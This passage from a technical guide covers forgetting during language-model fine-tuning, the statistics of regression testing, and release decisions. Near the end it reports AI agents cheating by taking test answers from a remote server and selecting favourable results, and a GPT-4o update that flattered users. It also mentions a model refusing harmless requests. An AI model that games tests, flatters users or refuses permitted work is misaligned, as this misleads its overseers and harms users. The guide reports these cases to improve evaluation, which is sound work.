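where $\bar{L}$ is a running average of the loss. An average loss of 4 halves the base rate, and a loss of 0.25 doubles it unless the maximum is lower. The formula limits the worst case and doesn't predict how much a model will actually forget, so the evidence for it has to come from experiments.

With FINCH, Qwen3-4B learned the facts almost equally well, at 83.3%, but lost only 2.6 points on TruthfulQA and gained 3.3 on recognising hallucinations. Since both models learned the same facts, the facts can't explain most of the loss in truthfulness. Large updates early in training seem to have caused much of it.

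The same experiment compares several other remedies. In the table, "change" is the average change over HellaSwag, WinoGrande (another commonsense test), IFEval and MMLU.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B, change | Llama-3-8B, new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B, change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.5 | – | 52.8 | – |
| Ordinary SFT | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
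| Lower weight on unlikely tokens (TALR) | 62.5 | −2.5 | 63.3 | −4.8 |
| Penalty for changing the weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| Averaging old and new weights | 82.5 | −15.7 | 80.8 | −20.2 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small learning rate protected general ability but lowered scores on the new facts by 14 to 18 points. Lin and colleagues, who recommended it, had found a much better trade-off on specialised domains. Invented biographies probably require a larger change to the model than those domains did, just as the bar exam required a larger change than tool use did.

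Lin and colleagues' method, TALR, shows the same conflict. It multiplies each token's loss by $p^{1/\tau}$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. In the version described in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), $\tau$ is the median loss of the replies in the batch, and no weight falls below 0.01. If $\tau$ is 0.5, a token with probability 0.9 gets a weight of 0.81, and one with probability 0.1 gets 0.01. Lin and colleagues found that TALR gave the best balance among the methods they tried, though none removed the trade-off completely. Like DFT, it does badly when the unlikely tokens are the new facts.

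In this comparison, models trained with low-rank adapters (LoRA) forgot somewhat less than models trained with ordinary SFT and learned almost as much. But when Marek and colleagues fine-tuned their 205-million-parameter model on mathematical text, LoRA led to less learning and more forgetting than full training. LoRA saves memory, but these results give developers little reason to rely on it to protect against forgetting.

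Averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models is normally meant to produce a compromise between them, so its poor results here are surprising. They may be due to how Prashant and colleagues chose the settings. For each baseline, they reported the checkpoint with the highest score on the new facts, a rule that Joshi and colleagues found can hide severe forgetting. This rule could favour an average that stays close to an aggressively trained model. A fair test would compare several averages on both new and old skills. This would take little compute because averaging requires no further training.

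Sometimes the best way to protect benchmark scores is to leave the facts out of the training data. If users don't need the model to remember them, the developer can supply them in the prompt or, as Reflection did with Beam, teach the model to decline questions about them.

### Changes in format and length

In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, most of the forgetting appeared in tests that required a written response, including code, mathematics, instruction following and refusals, while multiple-choice scores remained fairly stable. The model may therefore still have the knowledge but fail to answer in the form the test requires. But the written tests also measure different skills from the multiple-choice ones, so Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same skill in both forms.

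Some tests require both a new skill and an old one, so training can improve the new skill and still lower the score. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that SFT lowered general-capability scores by an average of 33.2 points. One of its tests, MathIF, sets a mathematics problem with an extra condition, such as using only lowercase letters. A model that solves the problem but ignores the condition fails, even if training has improved its mathematics.

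Longer outputs can also lower benchmark scores. After the main byte-level run, Zhang and colleagues used preference training to stop the model repeating itself. On 300 GSM8K problems, accuracy fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, while average output length rose from 1,198 to 3,681 tokens. When they fine-tuned the model on its own clean replies before preference training, choosing the shortest correct ones for logic problems, accuracy after preference training was 92.7%.

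A later round nearly eliminated the repetition, but mostly because the model had stopped reasoning. In 211 of 252 answers, the reasoning was shorter than 60 characters. The selection rule had favoured the shortest replies, which often had almost no reasoning. Zhang and colleagues changed the rule so that the preferred and rejected replies had similar lengths and differed mainly in whether they contained the fault. The same bias can enter an SFT set if a developer keeps only the shortest correct replies.

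A developer can check for these problems by reading a sample of failed answers and counting how many reached the length limit or contained no answer the scoring software could find. If the answers are correct but in the wrong format, the model needs training examples that follow an explicit format request, mixed with examples in other formats. Testing with and without reasoning can also help. The byte model's IFEval score fell from 81.9% to 76.2% without reasoning but barely changed with it, so the model could still follow the instructions when it reasoned first.

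## Testing for regressions and deciding whether to release

A lower score after fine-tuning can mean that the model has lost an ability, that the scoring software can no longer parse its answers, or that the difference is due to chance. A steady score can also hide losses. Developers should plan the comparison before training, because it is easy to find a reason to ignore an unwelcome result after seeing it.

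### The procedure

1. Choose the baseline checkpoint, and keep a copy that can go back into service.
2. Fix the prompts, sampling settings, token limit and scoring software.
3. Choose tests for knowledge, reasoning, code, tool use, long context, instruction following, refusals and multi-turn chat.
4. Write down the largest acceptable fall on each test.
5. Train with several random seeds.
6. Run the baseline and the new models on the same questions, and save every answer.
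7. Find out why any scores changed.
8. Retrain or release.

Comparing a new model with two baselines is often better than using only one. A comparison with the model already in use shows what users would lose, and a comparison with a model trained the same way but without the new data shows the effect of that data. In its trait study, Google DeepMind measured chat quality against a model trained only on the ordinary SFT data. It also compared that baseline with itself and got a win rate of about 50%, as expected. A result far from 50% would have meant that the comparison was faulty.

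The scoring software matters as much as the prompts. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's output. The model's GSM8K score rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

The model should be tested with the sampling settings users will get. Lowering the temperature makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against doing this to reduce random variation, because it changes the behaviour being tested and can make scores vary more from question to question. It is safer to ask each question several times and average the results. In Miller's example with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from about 13 points to 7.5.

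### Choosing tests that can still show a fall

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when it can't reliably separate the best models and their scores are close to the highest recorded. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks were highly saturated. A benchmark's age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, though only four of the benchmarks had private questions.

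For strong models, HumanEval, GSM8K and the original MMLU are now too easy to show a modest loss. A model that can do competition mathematics may lose much of that skill before it starts failing grade-school problems. These tests can still expose a severe failure, as GSM8K did when the byte-level model began to repeat itself. They also remain useful for weaker models, such as an 8-billion-parameter model that solves 58% of HumanEval, because their scores are low enough for a modest loss to show.

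Reports from 2026 use harder tests, often alongside older ones:

| Ability | Tests in 2026 reports | What to record besides the score |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and science | MMLU-Pro, GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam | Refusals of harmless questions |
| Mathematical reasoning | AIME 2026, APEX | Answers cut off at the token limit |
| Code | SWE-Bench, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Failures caused by the test environment |
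| Tool use | BFCL | Calls with the wrong syntax |
| Long context | LongBench-v2 | Score at each document length |
| Instruction following | IFEval, MathIF | Which instructions the model missed |
| Refusals | Harmful requests and similar harmless ones | Both refusal rates |
| Multi-turn chat | Side-by-side comparisons, five-turn audits | Score at each turn |

A harder benchmark isn't always a better one. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's findings about SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of software repair tasks. Many of the tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected working solutions, and scores increasingly reflected whether a model had seen the same code repositories in training.

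When no harder test exists, models' answers to an easy one may still help predict their ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method in which an LLM judge compares pairs of correct solutions from different models, and its preferences are used to predict how well those models would do on harder questions. These predictions had about a fifth of the error of predictions from the saturated scores alone. The method was less reliable in earlier periods, and in mathematics and science it failed to beat the saturated scores in four of ten tests. The study also compared separate models, whereas fine-tuning can change a model's style enough to mislead a judge.

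### Setting tolerances

A tolerance is the largest drop in a test score that the developer will accept. It should depend on what the assistant is for. A bank might allow its customer-service model to lose 4 points in competition mathematics but only 1 point in tool use. Few developers state tolerances publicly. Singh audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one stored with less numerical precision, was equivalent to the original. None of the claims came with a numerical margin declared in advance.

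The tolerance determines how many questions the test needs. If the true change is zero, the number that gives an 80% chance of ruling out a fall larger than $m$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{m}\right)^2 d$$

Here $d$ is the share of questions that exactly one of the two models gets right. The 1.645 limits the risk of accepting a fall as large as $m$ to 5%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. If the models differ on 10% of questions, a tolerance of 3 points needs about 690 questions, 2 points about 1,550, and 1 point about 6,200.

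Singh calculates that testing with a 2-point margin typically requires 749 questions on GPQA, 1,184 on GSM8K and 2,164 on MMLU, based on public data comparing compressed models with their originals. GPQA is harder than MMLU but requires fewer questions, because compression changes fewer of the models' answers on it. Fine-tuning usually changes a model more than compression does, so these figures are probably minimums for fine-tuned models.

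Many popular tests are far too small for this. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, HumanEval has 164 and each year's AIME has 30. A developer can combine several tests of the same ability, or accept a wider tolerance and say so.

### Whether a two-point fall is real

Suppose accuracy on 1,000 questions falls from 82% to 80%. If the two scores came from independent samples of questions, the standard error of the difference would be

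$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82 \times 0.18}{1000} + \frac{0.80 \times 0.20}{1000}} = 0.0175$$

The fall is then 0.02 / 0.0175, or about 1.1 standard errors. Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

But both models answered the same questions, so most of the variation in difficulty cancels out. Only the questions on which the models differ carry information about the change. Let $b$ be the number of answers that turned from right to wrong and $c$ the number that turned from wrong to right. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) gives the paired standard error for this kind of comparison before and after fine-tuning:

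$$\text{SE} = \frac{\sqrt{(b+c) - (c-b)^2/n}}{n}$$

If 60 answers changed from right to wrong and 40 from wrong to right, the standard error is 0.998 points, so the 2-point fall is 2.0 standard errors. The 95% interval runs from almost no fall to a fall of almost 4 points. If 110 had changed from right to wrong and 90 from wrong to right, the fall would still be 2 points but only 1.4 standard errors. A reader can't judge the strength of the evidence from the two percentages alone, so a developer should save every answer.

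*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) recommends an exact version of this test that detects only losses in accuracy. If the model's underlying accuracy had not changed, each of the 100 changed answers would be as likely to turn wrong as right. The probability of at least 60 turning wrong, the p-value, would then be 2.8%. A test for changes in either direction would give a p-value of 5.7%, just above the usual 5% threshold. The developer should choose between the two tests before seeing the results.

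A statistically significant fall can be too small to matter, so *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, counts a fall as a regression only if it is both statistically significant and larger than a chosen minimum. But a test with too few questions will rarely find a significant fall, so a damaged model can pass. *AgentAssay* also treats the two sets of results as independent, which would make it miss the fall in this example.

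Comparing an interval with the tolerance avoids both problems. In the example, the 90% interval for the fall in score runs from 0.4 to 3.6 points. The model passes if the tolerance is 4 points, because the whole interval is within it. If the tolerance is 2 or 3 points, the result is inconclusive and the developer needs to test the model on more questions.

Running many tests creates false alarms. If a new model is exactly as good as its baseline on 20 independent benchmarks, a 5% threshold will flag one of them on average and has a 64% chance of flagging at least one. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) applies it to 36 comparisons. If the fall in the example were one of 20 results and had the smallest p-value of the 20, the correction would raise that p-value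 from 2.8% to 57%.

Such a strict correction can also hide a real loss. For a release decision, it is usually better to respond to a flagged result by testing the same ability again on new questions, because a real loss will probably show up again and a false alarm probably won't.

The formulas also assume that the questions are independent. Miller found that the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, was three times as large once the calculation allowed for this grouping. Replies within a conversation are also related, so a test with 100 five-turn conversations is much less informative than one with 500 separate questions.

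### Differences between training runs

The paired test shows whether one checkpoint is worse than another, but not whether the recipe caused the drop, because the same recipe can produce a noticeably different model with a different random seed. The seed determines the order of the training examples and, when developers use LoRA, the starting values of the added weights.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* reports three runs of training a 36-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek. The runs differed only in their seed, and their average scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point spread was larger than the effect of any change the researchers had made to the data or the recipe, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down.

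They calculated that, with variation that large, reliably detecting a 6.3-point difference between two recipes would take about 11 runs of each, and detecting a 3.2-point difference would take about 40 of each. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the variation, though, and it can be smaller. The five Tulu 3 runs described earlier had averages within 0.3 points of one another.

The low Greek score was partly a formatting failure. That model left out the requested answer line on 41% of questions, compared with 10% and 3% for the other two, although its reasoning was about the same length on average. Changing the seed can therefore affect one behaviour strongly and another hardly at all, so developers should measure the variation separately for each important test.

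Generating the answers adds more variation. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) reports testing fixed checkpoints on AIME 2024 with three sampling seeds. The scores had standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points, even though each score was an average of 32 attempts per problem. With one attempt per problem, the standard deviation would be more than five times as large.

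If several training runs cost too much, a developer can estimate noise by comparing the last few checkpoints of one run, as *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes. This method would probably miss an occasional bad run like the one that scored 68.7, because all the checkpoints share the same seed.

The developer will release only one of the trained models, so that model has to pass the tests itself. Choosing the best of three runs by their test scores also makes the chosen model look better than it is, so it should pass on questions that weren't used to choose it.

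### Changed answers behind a stable average

In the worked example, 100 answers changed although the score fell by only 20, which is normal. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) reported that compressing a model could switch 5% or more of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right while accuracy moved by 2% or less. Models with many changed answers also did worse in multi-turn conversation. In Singh's collection of 1,707 comparisons, the typical number of changed answers was about five times the net change. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 of the comparisons, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

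Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, applied the same idea to fine-tuning. They argue that learning one fact doesn't make up for forgetting another. A model that forgets one US president and learns a different one gets the same score, but it has still lost knowledge. Across nearly 30 combinations of model and training method, they found that turning a base model into an assistant usually caused low to moderate forgetting, with the largest losses in knowledge and culture. Mathematics often improved a lot, so an overall average could rise despite those losses.

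On multiple-choice tests, some changes are only luck. A model that guessed correctly before training may guess wrongly afterwards. For questions with $k$ options, Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions that turn wrong by chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}} = \frac{1 - a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1 - a_{\text{after}})$$

where $a$ is accuracy. With four options and the scores in the example, this is 0.18 / 3 × 0.20, or 1.2%. Subtracting it from the 6% of answers that turned wrong leaves 4.8% as apparent forgetting.

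This correction is probably too small because it assumes that the questions a model guesses before training are unrelated to those it misses afterwards. They are likely to be much the same hard questions. If the model guessed at random both times on the same 24% of questions, chance alone would turn 4.5% of all answers from right to wrong. Asking each question several times is therefore a better way to separate luck from forgetting.

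Running the baseline twice with different sampling seeds shows how many answers change without any training. The developer can then sort the answers that became wrong after fine-tuning by subject. If 20 out of 60 such answers are about medicine, which makes up only 5% of the questions, the model may have a serious problem that a 2-point fall in the average doesn't show.

### Telling lost ability from other failures

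The quickest way to diagnose a regression is to sort the answers into three groups: correct, complete but wrong, and unfinished or unreadable. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) uses this method to explain why some models do badly at high temperatures. In six models, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.3 increased the share of unfinished or unreadable answers on MMLU-Pro by 26 to 78 percentage points. Three of the six did badly mainly because they often failed to reach an answer, since their accuracy on the answers they finished was within a point of what they achieved on the same questions without random sampling.

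Scoring software can hide this on GSM8K, because incoherent text usually contains a number and a program that searches for numbers will grade it as a wrong answer. The developer should therefore count answers that reach the token limit separately, whatever grade they get.

The Greek reasoning model shows how much of a drop in benchmark scores can come from answer format. Its developers scored all its answers, then only those that used the requested answer line.

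| Test | Original, all answers | Fine-tuned, all answers | Original, correct format | Fine-tuned, correct format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 92.9 | 83.3 | 96.0 | 95.8 |
| Commonsense | 82.4 | 75.8 | 82.8 | 78.8 |
| Logic | 42.6 | 37.3 | 42.7 | 39.5 |

Nearly all of a 9.6-point fall in mathematics disappeared, but more than half of the fall in commonsense and logic remained. This method is imperfect because a model may follow the format mainly on easier questions. A stronger check is to ask the same questions again in a more restrictive answer format. In an earlier experiment, all 12 fine-tuned versions appeared to lose about 3 points on commonsense questions, but with a restricted format they scored 1.7 points higher than the original. Repeating the training 12 times did not reveal the error because every run used the same misleading test.

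Some failures have to be read closely to find their cause. Harmon and colleagues found that models trained heavily on code sometimes buried the answer inside a program, or gave a number when the test asked for an option's letter. *JFinBench* (2026), a test based on Japanese financial exams, uses GPT-5.1 to sort failed answers by cause, including arithmetic mistakes, format errors and correct answers that the scorer marked wrong. One of the researchers checked 30 of them by hand.

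Better formatting can also hide a loss of accuracy. In *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?*, the scoring software couldn't read 26.1% of a 2-billion-parameter model's answers to Bangla legal questions before fine-tuning, but only 0.2% afterwards. Suppose a model gives readable answers to 74% of questions and gets 70% of those right, for an overall score of 52%. If training makes every answer readable but accuracy on readable answers falls to 60%, the overall score still rises to 60%. Evaluations should therefore report accuracy on readable answers next to the overall score, even when the overall score improves.

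Developers need to count refusals separately, because a safety correction can lower a chemistry score simply by making the model decline harmless chemistry questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both rates are needed, since the first doesn't show that Beam didn't comply with nearly a fifth of the harmless requests. For an assistant with tools, the developer also has to check that an apparent refusal isn't a failure to call the tool.

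Shorter answers mainly affect tests graded by an LLM judge. If the chat score falls but scores on tests with exact answers hold, the developer can ask both models for replies of the same length and compare them again. If the gap closes, that suggests the model's usual reply length has changed, which may be a deliberate improvement. If the exact-answer scores fall too, shorter reasoning may be the cause, and the developer can repeat those tests while instructing the model to work through each problem in full.

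After these checks, the remaining problem is answers that are complete, readable and wrong. Even then, the knowledge may not be gone. Harmon and colleagues point out that their measure also counts knowledge the model still has but no longer produces in response to the prompt. Sampling ten answers to each question, or adding worked examples to the prompt, can help show whether the model still has the knowledge. If the correct answer comes back, the model probably needs training to produce knowledge it still has. If it never does, the knowledge is more likely to be lost, and the remedies for forgetting apply.

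### How contaminated data hides a loss

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, have entered the training data. The model can then improve on those questions by memorising the answers while its underlying ability gets worse.

Suppose a model's true accuracy on a test falls from 80% to 76%, but a tenth of the questions were in the SFT data and the model now gets all of those right. The overall score is 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 100 = 78.4%, so a 4-point loss looks like 1.6 points. If a sixth of the questions had leaked, the score would still be 80%.

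The opposite error is also possible. If the baseline memorised some of the test during pretraining, later training may weaken that memory and lower the score without affecting the skill the test is meant to measure.

Model-written data makes contamination harder to find. A teacher model that has memorised a benchmark may paraphrase or translate its questions, and a search for long matching phrases will miss these versions. The developer should also search for questions with similar meanings, then report results separately for benchmark questions that overlap with the training data and those that don't. A lower score on the questions that don't overlap is a warning even if the total score is steady.

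New test questions are safer only if they were written after all the data used by the model and its teacher was collected. AIME publishes new problems every year, and *JFinBench* can add questions from the latest certification exams.

Test data can also leak when AI agents do the research. In a study of agents that devise safety corrections, Anthropic found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Claude's methods included taking test answers from a remote server and selecting favourable results. Any person or agent choosing the training data should therefore have no access to the final test.

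### What standard checks miss

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days after the full release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model's evaluation results generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well.

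The failure came from an update that combined several changes, not from SFT alone. The changes included new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data, and each had looked beneficial when tested separately. One added an RL reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Developers therefore need to test the combined update, even if each change has passed its own tests.

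The A/B test was also a poor check on this fault. It used measures such as thumbs-up ratings and users' preferences, and the new reward trained the model to earn the same kind of approval, so agreeable replies could raise both the reward and the test results. A release test should include at least one measure that training didn't reward.

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. It has since said it will add such tests and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. This rule is sensible for smaller developers too, because testers can notice problems that nobody has thought to measure, although their impressions are weak evidence of how common those problems are.

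Anthropic acknowledges a similar limit in its automated-researcher study. It rejected a correction only if it harmed capabilities in a limited set chosen in advance, so the corrections it accepted may have damaged capabilities outside that set. Some faults are also too rare or too new to have a benchmark.

No test suite can remove this limit, but a developer can reduce it. Testers can compare the new model with the baseline on a varied sample of real requests, including long conversations, without knowing which is which, and report anything unusual. The developer should keep a few tests hidden until the final decision. The developer can then release the model to a small group first, watch for complaints about problems the tests didn't cover, and keep the baseline ready to restore. OpenAI first changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, then the next day started a full rollback that took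 about 24 hours.

### Deciding when the results are mixed

A model is ready for a limited release if it improves on its target and stays within every tolerance, and it isn't ready if it has a confirmed loss in an essential ability. Most results fall between these two cases and are harder to judge.

| Result | Decision |
|---|---|
| The target improves, but one interval extends past its tolerance | Test more questions on that ability before deciding |
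| One of 20 benchmarks shows a significant fall | Repeat with new questions, and treat the fall as real if it returns |
| A confirmed fall exceeds its tolerance, and the wrong answers are complete and readable | Retrain with gentler settings, replay or more data for that skill |
| The fall disappears when the scoring ignores format | Correct the format first if users or software depend on it; otherwise release and report both scores |
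| The average is steady, but newly wrong answers cluster in one subject | Test that subject separately, and retrain if users rely on it |
| Harmful replies become rarer, but refusals of harmless requests exceed their tolerance | Retrain with more harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones |
| Training runs disagree by more than the improvement | Don't credit the recipe; release a checkpoint only if it passes on unused questions |
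| The score is steady overall but falls on uncontaminated questions | Base the decision on the uncontaminated questions |
| Scores and user ratings are good, but testers report strange behaviour | Delay the release, write a test for the behaviour and run it on both models |
| Nothing gets worse, but the target doesn't improve | Keep the baseline, since a new model brings unmeasured risks for no benefit |
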